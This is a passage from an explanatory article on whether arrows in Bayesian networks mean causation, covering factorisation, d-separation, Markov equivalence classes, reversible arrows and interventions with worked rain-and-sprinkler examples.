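# Do the arrows in a Bayesian network mean causation? Why causal direction is often underdetermined

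## What does an arrow in a Bayesian network say?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows which, together with tables of probabilities, stores a probability distribution compactly. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) dates the idea to the late 1970s, when it began as a model of reading comprehension, in which a reader combines expectations about meaning with the evidence of the words. Bayesian networks became popular in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, and later in medical diagnosis, speech recognition and genetic counselling. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) traces such diagrams back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, whose 1921 work led to a method that economists and sociologists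 later adopted for drawing causal models.

The mathematical definition of a Bayesian network doesn't involve causation. Newcomers naturally read the arrows as causal because in most published examples they run from causes to effects. Understanding the definition requires a little probability.

### One distribution, two arrows

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether it rained last night or whether the pavement is wet this morning. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true, which equals P(A and B) divided by P(B).

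Suppose it rains on one night in five, so P(rain) = 0.2. After a rainy night the pavement is wet nine times in ten, so P(wet | rain) = 0.9. After a dry night, dew or a street cleaner wets it one time in ten, so P(wet | no rain) = 0.1. These three probabilities are all we need to specify a network with a single arrow, rain → wet. Multiplying the probability of rain or no rain by the conditional probability of a wet or dry pavement gives the joint distribution. For example, the probability of rain and a wet pavement is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

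The same distribution fits a network with the arrow reversed, wet → rain. The probability of rain and a wet pavement is 0.18, and the probability of no rain and a wet pavement is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so P(wet) = 0.26. Then P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 9/13, or about 0.69. The pavement is not wet with probability 0.74, which includes 0.02 for nights when it rains, so P(rain | not wet) = 0.02 / 0.74 = 1/37, or a little under 0.03. Like the original network, this one is fully specified by three numbers, here P(wet), P(rain | wet) and P(rain | not wet).

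| Combination | Computed from rain → wet | Computed from wet → rain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain, wet | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.26 × 9/13 | 0.18 |
| rain, not wet | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 × 1/37 | 0.02 |
| no rain, wet | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.26 × 4/13 | 0.08 |
| no rain, not wet | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.74 × 36/37 | 0.72 |

The two networks agree in every row, so they make the same predictions about what one would observe. We know that wet pavements don't cause rain from our knowledge of weather, not from the last column. The direction of the arrow matters when predicting the effect of an action, such as hosing down the pavement, because a joint distribution alone doesn't determine that effect.

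### From two variables to many

A network saves nothing over a plain table when there are only two variables, but it can save a lot when there are many. A table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, which is over a billion for thirty variables. Pearl (1986) starts from this problem in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*. People plainly don't carry such tables in their heads, but they do seem to know, often with some confidence, which things are relevant to which.

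Two variables X and Y are independent when learning X gives no information about Y, so that P(Y | X) = P(Y). They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when learning X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. In symbols, P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z), or equivalently P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). The relation is symmetric, because swapping X and Y in the second equation leaves it unchanged.

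The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The descendants of B are the variables reachable from B by following arrows forwards.

Pearl's stock example has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from season to rain and to sprinkler, from rain and from sprinkler to wet, and from wet to slippery. The network stores one table for each variable given its parents, and the joint distribution is their product:

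P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The general rule, the factorisation, has the same form for any directed acyclic graph:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all i, of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Season has four values here and the other variables have two, so a full table would have 64 entries, 63 of them free because the entries must sum to 1. The network needs only 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 17 free entries.

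Those savings come from assumptions. Every joint distribution obeys the chain rule of probability, which takes the variables in some order and conditions each on all the earlier ones: P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. In the pavement example, the last factor begins as P(slippery | season, rain, sprinkler, wet). It reduces to P(slippery | wet) only if the season, the rain and the sprinkler give no further information about slipperiness once we know whether the pavement is wet. Each deletion therefore assumes a conditional independence. Together, the deletions amount to the Markov condition: each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) derives the factorisation from this condition by deleting variables in this way. The condition can also be derived from the factorisation, so the two are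 equivalent.

The information in the graph therefore comes from the missing arrows. If every pair of variables is connected by an arrow, the graph fits every possible joint distribution. In the teaching notes *Directed graphical models*, Murphy (2006) accordingly emphasizes the missing edges when explaining what such a graph represents.

The presence of an arrow is a much weaker constraint than its absence, because it allows dependence without requiring it. One can keep the arrow rain → wet and set P(wet | rain) and P(wet | no rain) both to 0.26, and the result is a valid Bayesian network in which rain and wetness are independent. A graph without its probability tables therefore represents a set of distributions, all those that factorise along its arrows, and this set always includes distributions in which all the variables are independent. Filling in the tables selects one distribution from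 the set. Inferring dependence from the presence of an arrow requires a further assumption that rules out arrows with no corresponding dependence.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The Markov condition lists some independences directly, and others follow from it. We can find them all by examining paths, which are sequences of arrows joined end to end, whichever way each arrow points. At every variable in the middle of a path, the arrows meet in one of three arrangements, and the pavement network contains all three.

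Rain → wet → slippery is a chain. Rain makes a slippery pavement more likely, so the two ends are generally dependent. Conditioning on the middle variable, which means taking its value as known, removes the dependence. Someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing about its slipperiness from hearing that it rained. For a chain X → Y → Z, the joint distribution factorises as P(x, y, z) = P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y). Dividing by P(y) gives P(x, z | y). Since P(x) × P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y), we get P(x, z | y) = P(x | y) × P(z | y), which is the definition of X and Z being conditionally independent given Y.

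In a fork, both arrows point away from the middle variable, as in rain ← season → sprinkler. Where summers are dry, a running sprinkler suggests summer and therefore less rain, so rain and the sprinkler are dependent. Once the season is known, the sprinkler gives no further information about rain. Dividing the factorisation P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y) by P(y) gives the same product as it did for the chain. A chain and a fork therefore imply the same conditional independence, although their arrows differ.

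Suppose someone records two variables in the fork, rain and sprinkler use, but not the season. The two will correlate because the season influences both. An unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones in this way is a hidden common cause. A network of only rain and sprinkler use needs an arrow between them, because without one it would imply that they are independent. The arrow can point either way and the network can still represent the probabilities correctly, even though neither variable influences the other.

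At a collider, two arrows meet head to head, as in rain → wet ← sprinkler, and conditioning has the opposite effect, creating a dependence that wasn't there before. Murphy gives the example of two coins, each showing 0 or 1, and their sum. The graph is first coin → sum ← second coin. When the sum is unknown, the coins are independent; if they are fair, the second shows 1 with probability one half whatever the first shows. If we learn that the sum is 1 but haven't seen the first coin, the second still has an even chance of showing 1. If we then see that the first shows 0, the second must show 1.

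Statisticians call this explaining away. A person who finds the pavement wet suspects rain, then suspects it less after hearing that the sprinkler was running. Pearl points out that learning only that the pavement is slippery, a descendant of wet, also makes rain and sprinkler dependent, even for someone who knows the season.

These cases combine into a single test, called d-separation, for whether X and Y are independent given a set of known variables. The test checks every path between X and Y. A path is blocked if it contains a known variable at which the arrows form a chain or a fork, or a collider that is unknown and has no known descendants. If every path is blocked, X and Y are conditionally independent in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in some of these distributions, but not necessarily all.

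When only the season is known, both paths between rain and sprinkler are blocked. The path through season is blocked because season is the middle of a fork and its value is known, and the path through wet is blocked because wet is a collider and nothing is known about it. If slippery is also known, it gives information about wet, which opens the path through wet.

The direction of an arrow affects this test only by determining which variables are colliders and which are downstream of them. Some arrows can therefore be reversed without changing any independence, as with the arrow between rain and wet.

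### Why people read the arrows as causes

Part of the confusion comes from the early papers. In *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl (1985) defined the arrows as "direct causal influences". The abstract of the longer journal article a year later used "direct dependencies" instead, and in the text Pearl reserved the name "causal network" for cases where people perceive the interactions as causal. In other cases, he wrote, the direction of the arrows "mainly provides computational convenience". The 2014 chapter contains both readings. It opens with a definition of the links as causal influences, but some pages later Pearl grants that the independence reading does not necessarily imply causation and holds for any ordering of the variables.

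Teaching material tends to present the arrows as causal. Murphy offers "causes" as an informal reading of an arrow, but adds that in plain statistical use the arrows encode only independence assumptions. *What are Bayesian Networks?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines the networks as representing "cause-and-effect relationships between variables", so a reader who relies on that definition alone will take every arrow to be causal.

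People still read arrows as causal partly because doing so helps them build networks. The chain rule works with the variables in any order, but some orders allow far more arrows to be deleted than others. Pearl imagines a row of independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. If the coins come first in the order, each needs only an arrow to the detector, so ten coins need ten arrows. If the detector comes first, every pair of variables needs an arrow, 55 in all, because the coins are dependent on one another given the detector's state. Both networks represent the same distribution. Experts who draw arrows from causes to effects usually produce a network like the first, with small tables that they can fill in from experience. Pearl thought this was why people agree so readily on how such a graph should look.

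Compactness is a good reason to draw a network in causal order, but it gives little reason to infer causes from a network whose origin is unknown. In the rain example, both directions require three numbers, so compactness doesn't favour either. Dawid (2024), a Cambridge statistician, argues most forcefully against this inference in *What Is a Causal Graph?*. He writes that the arrows of a purely probabilistic graph have "no intrinsic meaning" and compares them to the construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. He finds it somewhat odd that arrows can represent conditional independence, since the relation is symmetric, and he calls inferring causes from them "reification", the mistake of confusing a map with its territory.

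Pearl's view is slightly more moderate. He holds that a single arrow may have no causal meaning, but that the patterns of independence in these graphs are typical of causal systems. He finds some of these patterns, especially the collider, hard to make sense of without causation.

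## Which arrows can be reversed without changing the predictions?

The arrow between rain and a wet pavement can point either way without changing any probabilities. In a larger network, we can reverse some arrows on their own, some only if we reverse others with them, and some not at all. To tell them apart, we have to separate two reasons why one distribution can have several graphs. First, anyone who builds a network must take the variables in some order, and a different order can produce a different graph. Second, two graphs can imply exactly the same independences even though some of their arrows point in opposite directions.

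### The order of the variables

A standard textbook by the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman gives a procedure for building a network from a known distribution. The procedure adds the variables one at a time in a chosen order. For each new variable, it finds the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the new one independent of the other earlier variables. It then draws an arrow from each member of that set to the new variable and fills in the new variable's table of conditional probabilities. Deleting any arrow from the finished graph would imply an independence that the distribution doesn't have. Such a graph is called a minimal I-map, where the "I" stands for independence.

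In *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, Zack M. Davis (2023) runs the procedure on an invented table of sixteen probabilities, one for each combination of rain, sprinkler, wet and slippery. In this table, it rains on a quarter of days, the sprinkler runs on one day in seven whatever the weather, and the pavement is wet on 8 days in 25. Davis takes the variables in the order wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain.

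Wet comes first and has no parents. Sprinkler comes next. If it were independent of wet, the probability of both would be 8/25 × 1/7, or about 0.05, but the table gives 169/1400, or about 0.12, so the graph needs an arrow from wet to sprinkler. Slippery needs only wet as a parent, because on wet days the probability that the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler is on equals the product of the two separate probabilities, 3/4 × 169/448, and the probabilities also multiply on dry days.

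The procedure adds rain last, and rain needs both wet and sprinkler as parents. On a wet day with the sprinkler off, the probability of rain is 30/31, or about 0.97. With the sprinkler on, it falls to 49/169, or about 0.29. This effect is called explaining away. Because wet is already in the network when the procedure adds rain, the dependence between sprinkler and rain has to appear as an arrow from sprinkler to rain.

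The resulting graph has arrows from wet to sprinkler, slippery and rain, and another from sprinkler to rain. Only the arrow from wet to slippery makes sense as a causal claim. Davis then repeats the procedure in the order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery and gets the graph people would draw by hand.

| | Rain-first network | Wet-first network |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of rain | none | wet, sprinkler |
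| Parents of sprinkler | none | wet |
| Parents of wet | rain, sprinkler | none |
| Parents of slippery | wet | wet |
| Arrows | 3 | 4 |
| Probabilities to specify | 8 | 9 |

Both networks give the same answer to every question about probabilities. In the rain-first network, the table for rain gives P(rain) = 1/4 directly. In the wet-first network, we add up the contributions from the four combinations of wet and sprinkler, 0.0350, 0.1929, 0.0007 and 0.0214, for a total of 1/4. The networks differ only in what they predict would happen if someone changed a variable from outside, for example by covering the pavement.

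Davis's arithmetic in the wet-first network was correct. The procedure adds arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, so with wet first and rain last, it could not add an arrow from rain to wet. Of the 24 possible orders, only two give the three-arrow graph. They start with rain and sprinkler, in either order, followed by wet and then slippery. The order slippery, rain, sprinkler, wet needs all six possible arrows and 15 probabilities, as many as the full table.

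One reader of Davis's post replied by changing the labels, so that "wet" means camping, "sprinkler" means swimming, "slippery" means eating s'mores and "rain" means being tired. The sixteen numbers are the same, but now the wet-first network looks right, because camping leads to swimming and s'mores, and both camping and swimming make people tired. (In that story it would be an odd coincidence for swimming and tiredness to be exactly independent overall, as they are in the table.) People see the rain-first network as causal largely because of its labels.

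The same thing happens with more realistic variables. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022), a review of methods for learning causal graphs, models the weights of two mice, their offspring and the offspring's offspring, along with whether someone has genetically modified the parents. The causal graph has five arrows. Another graph for the same distribution has six, including arrows from the offspring's weight to the weights of both parents, and all six are needed.

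### When two graphs imply the same independences

The rain-first and wet-first networks fit the same distribution, but their graphs are not Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply exactly the same conditional independences, so either can represent any distribution the other can. The rain-first graph implies that rain and the sprinkler are independent, whatever numbers go into its tables. The wet-first graph doesn't imply this, so with other numbers it could represent a distribution that the rain-first graph can't.

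You can tell whether two networks are equivalent by comparing their graphs. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow connects them in either direction. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents are not adjacent, such as rain → wet ← sprinkler in the rain-first network. Verma and Pearl (1990) proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures.

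Equivalent graphs must have the same adjacencies because the independences determine which variables are adjacent. If two variables are adjacent, the arrow between them is a path that no set of known variables can block. If they aren't adjacent, knowing the values of both variables' parents makes them independent.

Suppose A and B are both adjacent to C but not to each other. By the d-separation test, a set that makes A and B independent must exclude C if C is a collider and include C if it is the middle of a chain or a fork, so the independencies show whether C is a collider. The harder half of the proof shows that two graphs with the same adjacencies and v-structures imply the same independencies, because every open path in one has a matching open path in the other.

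The parents in a v-structure have to be non-adjacent because adjacent parents are dependent whatever else we condition on, so the collider can't be detected from a pattern of independence between them. If three variables are all adjacent to one another, their six possible orders give six different but equivalent graphs.

By the theorem, the rain-first network in Davis's example has no equivalents. The arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet are fixed because they form a v-structure. The arrow wet → slippery is fixed too, because reversing it would create new v-structures, such as rain → wet ← slippery. Even so, changing the order produced a different graph for the same distribution.

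The wet-first network has no v-structures, because rain's two parents are adjacent, and its class contains eight graphs. One of them is the rain-first network with a superfluous arrow from rain to sprinkler. So the absurd-looking arrow from wet to rain can be reversed without changing any implied independence. Every graph in the class still has the extra link between rain and the sprinkler.

### Turning a single arrow round

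Verma and Pearl's theorem compares two whole graphs. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives a rule for a single arrow. An arrow is reversible if turning it round, with all the others unchanged, gives an equivalent graph. The arrow X → Y is reversible exactly when the parents of Y are X and all the parents of X.

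The algebra takes one line. Write U for the parents that X and Y share. The factorisation contains one factor for X and one for Y, and by the definition of conditional probability:

P(x | u) × P(y | x, u) = P(x, y | u) = P(y | u) × P(x | y, u)

The left-hand side belongs to the graph with X → Y and the right-hand side to the graph with Y → X. Every other factor stays the same.

In the wet-first network, the arrow from sprinkler to rain meets the condition because sprinkler's only parent is wet, and rain's parents are wet and sprinkler. On wet days, the original tables give a probability of 169/448 × 49/169 = 49/448 that the sprinkler is on and it rains. After the reversal, P(rain | wet) = 319/448 and P(sprinkler | rain, wet) = 49/319, so the product is still 49/448. The two-variable rain example was the simplest case, where U is empty.

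To see why the condition is necessary, suppose first that Y has another parent Z that is not a parent of X. If Z and X aren't adjacent, reversing X → Y destroys the v-structure X → Y ← Z. If they are adjacent, the arrow between them must run from X to Z, so reversing X → Y creates the loop X → Z → Y → X. Now suppose that X has a parent W that is not a parent of Y. W and Y can't be adjacent, because an arrow from Y to W would already have formed a loop, so reversing X → Y creates the v-structure W → X ← Y.

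When the condition holds, any other parent of X or Y is a parent of both, so reversing the arrow neither creates nor removes a v-structure. Reversal also cannot create a loop, because that would require a second directed route from X to Y. The last variable before Y on that route would be a parent of Y, and therefore of X, so the original graph would already have contained a loop.

Some arrows can be reversed only after others. In the chain X → Y → Z, we can reverse X → Y because X has no parents and Y's only parent is X. We can't reverse Y → Z first, because Y has a parent that Z lacks, and reversing it alone would give the collider X → Y ← Z. But reversing X → Y gives the fork X ← Y → Z, where Y has no parents and Z's only parent is Y. We can then reverse Y → Z to get X ← Y ← Z, which is equivalent to the original chain.

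Chickering proved that this always works. Between any two equivalent graphs there is a sequence of such reversals, one for each arrow that differs, and every graph along the way is equivalent to both. (Chickering's own vocabulary is a little different: an arrow that can turn alone is "covered", and "reversible" also includes arrows like Y → Z, which point the other way in at least one equivalent graph.)

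Anything a single reversal leaves unchanged is therefore the same across the whole class, including the number of probabilities to specify. If X has r possible values and Y has s, their two tables need (r − 1) + r(s − 1) = rs − 1 numbers for each combination of their shared parents' values. Reversing the arrow swaps r and s, which leaves this total unchanged.

When people learn a graph from data, they usually compare networks using scores that reward a good fit and subtract a penalty for the number of probabilities to specify. Chickering shows that several standard scores give equivalent graphs the same score, because these graphs can fit any dataset equally well and receive the same penalty. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change this. Someone who reads the arrows as causes may still consider one of the graphs more plausible, but that preference has to come from something other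 than the data.

### One drawing for a whole class

Since equivalent graphs have the same adjacencies, a single drawing can represent all of them. Verma and Pearl start with every link undirected and add arrowheads wherever there is a v-structure. They then direct any remaining link that can point only one way without creating a new v-structure or a loop. Every graph in the class shares the arrows in the finished drawing, but each undirected link points one way in some graphs and the other way in the rest. Verma and Pearl called this drawing a completed pattern, and many later authors call it an essential graph.

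Pearl's five-variable pavement network shows how it works. The arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet form a v-structure, so they keep their arrowheads. The arrow from wet to slippery keeps its arrowhead too, for the same reason as in Davis's network. The links from season to rain and from season to sprinkler become undirected. They can't both point into season, because that would be a new v-structure, so the class has three members:

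- rain ← season → sprinkler
- rain → season → sprinkler
- rain ← season ← sprinkler

Everyone knows that sprinklers don't change the season, but the conditional independences among these five variables would be the same if they did.

### Why an undirected link is not a coin toss

The two directions of an undirected link can have different probabilities, even when every graph in the class is equally probable. The chain's summary graph is X – Y – Z, and its class has three members: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. The arrow runs from X to Y in one of them and from Y to X in two, so if we consider all three equally probable, the odds are two to one that Y → X.

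Someone could still assign even odds to the direction of each link without contradiction, but this would in effect rule out a common cause, even if they meant only to express ignorance. The arrows X → Y and Z → Y can't both be present, since together they would form a collider. If each has a probability of one half, the two chains take up all the probability, leaving none for the fork, in which Y causes both X and Z.

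With one more variable, even odds for the direction of each edge become incoherent. Kummerfeld (2021), in *A simple interpretation of undirected edges in essential graphs is wrong*, considers a hub H with undirected links to A, B and C. At most one arrow can point into H, because two would form a v-structure, so the class has four members: one in which H points to all the others, and three in which one of the others points to H. Even odds would give each of those three a probability of one half, but they are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

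Kummerfeld turns this into a Dutch book, a set of bets that looks attractive but guarantees a loss. An imaginary scientist, Steve, is offered three bets, one for each outer variable. Each pays $6 if the arrow points into H and costs $4 if it doesn't. If both directions are equally likely, each bet is worth $1 on average, so Steve takes all three. But he can win at most one, so he loses at least $2 (6 − 4 − 4 = −2), and he loses $12 if H is the source of every arrow.

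The remedy is to assign probabilities to whole graphs first, then find the probability of each arrow by adding up the probabilities of the graphs that contain it. Kummerfeld proves that no one can exploit a person who bets on arrows using these probabilities. The error can be easy to make in real analyses. Researchers often rerun a discovery algorithm on resampled data and count how often each arrow appears. Suppose that X → Y appears in 40 per cent of the runs and an undirected link in the other 60 per cent. Splitting the undirected links evenly between the two directions gives X → Y a probability of 70 per cent, but that isn't justified without looking at the rest of each graph.

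Lopsided links may be common. Among all 152 graphs with four variables and three arrows, Kummerfeld found that 46 per cent of the undirected links point the same way in three-quarters of the graphs in their class. This figure depends on treating every graph in a class as equally probable, which no data can justify. Kummerfeld's argument about the hub is stronger because it doesn't need that assumption.

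### How many graphs stay in play

A class can contain a single graph or millions. Gillispie and Perlman counted every class for up to ten variables in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, a 2001 paper cited here as 2013.

| Variables | Classes | Mean graphs per class | Classes with one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 11 | 2.27 | 36.4% |
| 5 | 8,782 | 3.33 | 29.8% |
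| 10 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.731 | 27.5% |

The mean class size levels off below four as variables are added, and at ten variables about 99 per cent of classes have 24 members or fewer. The largest class contains the graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent. These graphs have no v-structures, so all n! orderings of the variables give equivalent graphs, which makes 3,628,800 graphs for ten variables.

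The last column can make it seem that the arrows are fully determined more often than they are, because it counts classes rather than graphs. With ten variables, 27.5 per cent of the classes have one member, but only about 7 per cent of the graphs are alone in their class. In the other 93 per cent, at least one arrow remains underdetermined even if we know every independence exactly.

Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the levelling off continues. The expected class size of a graph picked uniformly at random from all those on n variables stays below a fixed constant as n grows. The proportion of graphs that are alone in their class also tends to a positive limit, estimated from simulations at roughly one in fourteen.

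This result depends heavily on picking graphs uniformly, so it is less encouraging than it sounds for anyone trying to learn causal direction from data. Almost all graphs are dense, because there are far more ways to arrange many arrows than few. In Gillispie and Perlman's count for ten variables, the classes cluster around 25 of the 45 possible arrows, so a typical variable is adjacent to five of the other nine, and few people would draw a causal graph that dense.

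Density affects how often arrows can be reversed because, under Chickering's rule, an arrow is reversible only if the variables at its two ends have the same other parents. In a dense graph, most variables have several parents drawn from many candidates, so the two ends of an arrow rarely meet this condition. A complete graph is an exception because all its variables are adjacent, so it can't contain a v-structure. In a sparse graph, many variables have one parent or none, so matches are common.

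In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) generate random graphs by including each possible arrow with probability p and starting again whenever the result contains a loop. Setting p to one half gives the uniform distribution that Schmid and Sly studied. If p instead shrinks as the number of variables grows, so that the average number of neighbours per variable stays roughly constant, they show that the size of the equivalence class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

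The proof uses arrows that run from a variable with no parents to a child with no other parents. Such an arrow is always reversible because neither variable has a parent outside the pair. If a graph contains k of these arrows and no two share a variable, each can be reversed independently, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members. Ten such arrows give at least 1,024 graphs, and twenty give more than a million. Jahn and colleagues show that a large sparse graph almost certainly contains many of them.

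However, the theorem describes a rate of growth and is little help with a graph of thirty variables. The constants in the proof are so unfavourable that the guaranteed number of separate reversible arrows doesn't reach one until 1/p is around 400,000. Real classes may well be large at much smaller values of 1/p, but the proof doesn't establish that, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of smaller graphs.

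*Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (2012) used simulations to search randomly through sparse classes with up to thousands of variables, and found that in most classes most links are directed. The undirected links form small separate pieces, and the number of pieces grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. This fits with class sizes growing exponentially, because the possibilities in separate pieces multiply. The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how many directions are in doubt. For example, a network with 200 links, of which 20 are undirected and separate from one another, has over a million equivalents even though the other 180 links are fixed.

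These counts all assume there are no hidden common causes. Jahn and colleagues drop that assumption by allowing double-headed arrows, where A ↔ B means that an unrecorded variable influences both A and B. For uniformly random graphs with such arrows, the expected size of a class grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of variables, and even dense graphs have very large classes.

With hidden common causes, it may be impossible to tell whether an arrow exists at all. Take A → B → C with a hidden common cause of B and C. While B is unknown, A and C are dependent through the chain. Once B is known, the chain is blocked, but B is also a collider on the path A → B ↔ C, so that path opens. A and C are dependent either way, so adding a direct arrow from A to C changes none of the independences. Some researchers always include such arrows by convention, which Jahn and colleagues think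 may make the equivalence classes smaller, but the convention isn't evidence that A influences C directly.

Loops add further ambiguity. A graph with a loop is no longer a Bayesian network, but a version of the d-separation test still applies. Jahn and colleagues show that reversing an entire loop gives an equivalent graph if we also redirect each arrow entering the loop from outside to the variable that originally came just before its target. We can reverse separate loops independently, so k loops again give 2^k combinations of directions. For uniformly random graphs that may contain loops, the expected size of an equivalence class grows at least exponentially with the number of variables.

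## What must be added before an arrow means a cause?

Markov equivalent graphs can represent the same observational distributions, but they can imply different results when someone intervenes to change a variable. Reading an arrow as a cause means using it to predict the results of such interventions, which requires assumptions that aren't part of the definition of a Bayesian network.

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

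An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone made X equal x in every case.

In the two-variable example, both rain → wet and wet → rain fit the probabilities. Suppose someone covers the pavement with a tarpaulin every night, so that it stays dry whatever the weather. If rain causes wetness, the tarpaulin replaces the process that determined whether the pavement was wet, so the table P(wet | rain) no longer applies, but P(rain) stays at 0.2. If wetness caused rain, the tarpaulin would replace P(wet) instead. The table P(rain | wet) would still apply, and the probability of rain would fall to P(rain | not wet), or 1/37. Hosing the pavement every night works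 the same way, with wet in place of dry.

| | P(rain) if rain → wet | P(rain) if wet → rain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees a dry pavement | 1/37 | 1/37 |
| Someone sees a wet pavement | 9/13 | 9/13 |
| Someone covers the pavement | 0.2 | 1/37 |
| Someone hoses the pavement | 0.2 | 9/13 |

The graphs agree in the top two rows, as they must, and disagree in the bottom two.

The same calculation works for a network of any size. The factorisation has one factor for each variable. To predict the effect of setting X, we drop the factor for X, keep all the others, and put in the chosen value wherever X appears as a parent:

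P(all the other variables | do(X = x)) = the product, over every variable except X, of P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), with X = x

This is the truncated factorisation. If someone switches on the sprinkler in Pearl's five-variable network, it gives

P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler = on) × P(slippery | wet)

The missing factor is P(sprinkler = on | season). A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running needs it because a running sprinkler is evidence about the season, but the person who switched the sprinkler on doesn't, since they learn nothing about the season by doing so.

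The formula gives absurd answers when a graph's arrows aren't causal. In the wet-first network from *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, it implies that covering the pavement would cut the probability of rain from 1/4 to about 0.03. It also implies that switching on the sprinkler would make rain less likely, even though rain and the sprinkler are exactly independent in the recorded data. Once the sprinkler's factor is removed, the probability of rain is 8/25 × 49/169 + 17/25 × 1/31, or about 0.11.

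### What someone claims by calling a network causal

Dropping one factor and keeping the rest is legitimate only if the intervention leaves the other factors unchanged. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) spells out what this requires. It starts from the collection of distributions that would result from every possible intervention, including no intervention. A graph is a causal Bayesian network for that collection if it meets three conditions.

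- The Markov condition holds after every intervention, as well as when nobody intervenes.
- Once someone has set a variable's parents, setting anything else makes no difference to it. Rain has no parents in rain → wet, so nothing done to the pavement can change P(rain).
- A variable responds to its parents' values in the same way whether those values arose naturally or someone set them. A rain machine would wet the pavement as often as real rain does.

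The last two conditions together amount to modularity, which means that each variable has its own mechanism and that replacing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. An ordinary Bayesian network has to meet only the Markov condition, and only for the case with no intervention. Many authors state this condition with "direct causes" in place of "parents" and call it the Causal Markov Condition. In a causal network, a missing arrow implies both a conditional independence and the absence of a direct effect.

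An action counts as "setting" a variable only if its side effects all follow from the change in that variable. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1995) uses a model of a car in which the battery and the fuel supply both affect whether it starts. Blowing up the car would make the battery fail, but it would also empty the fuel tank, so it doesn't count as setting the battery. Pouring the battery fluid onto the ground does count, because its only side effects follow from the dead battery.

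Mechanisms are also not always separate. Heckerman describes two buffers in series in a logic circuit, each meant to pass its input voltage along unchanged. The causal graph is the chain input → middle → output, so the input should give no information about the output once we know the middle voltage. But overheating can damage both buffers at once. If the input is high and the middle voltage is low, the first buffer has failed, which makes it more likely that the second has failed too. The input therefore still gives information about the output, even though every arrow is right. Adding the circuit's temperature to the graph accounts for this dependence, if we can measure it.

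The temperature is an omitted common cause, and the claim that there are none is often the hardest to defend. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pure example, in which someone rolls two dice and records only their sum and difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6, but if the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference must be zero. If the recorder instead writes down 2 for the sum regardless of the dice, the difference is still zero with probability 1/6. A graph with no arrow between sum and difference misses their dependence, while an arrow in either direction wrongly implies that setting one would affect the other. The correct graph has a double-headed arrow, which stands for the unrecorded dice.

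Including the hidden cause in the graph doesn't always make the effect of an intervention predictable. In another of their examples, X influences Y and a hidden fair coin influences both. Without intervention, X always matches the coin, and when X is 1, Y is 1 a quarter of the time. Observational data can't show how Y behaves when X and the coin disagree, because they disagree only when someone sets X. In one model, Y is always 1 when they disagree. Setting X to 1 makes them agree half the time, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. In a second model, Y still has a one-in-four chance of being 1 when they disagree, so the answer is 1/4. Both models have the same graph and the same observational distribution. This can't happen without hidden common causes, because the truncated factorisation then gives every interventional probability from the graph and observational data.

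### Do equivalent networks deserve equal scores?

In the mid-1990s, David Heckerman and co-workers, mainly at Microsoft Research, worked out how reading the arrows as causes affects learning a network from data. They used a Bayesian score, which multiplies the probability of a graph before seeing the data by the probability of the data given that graph.

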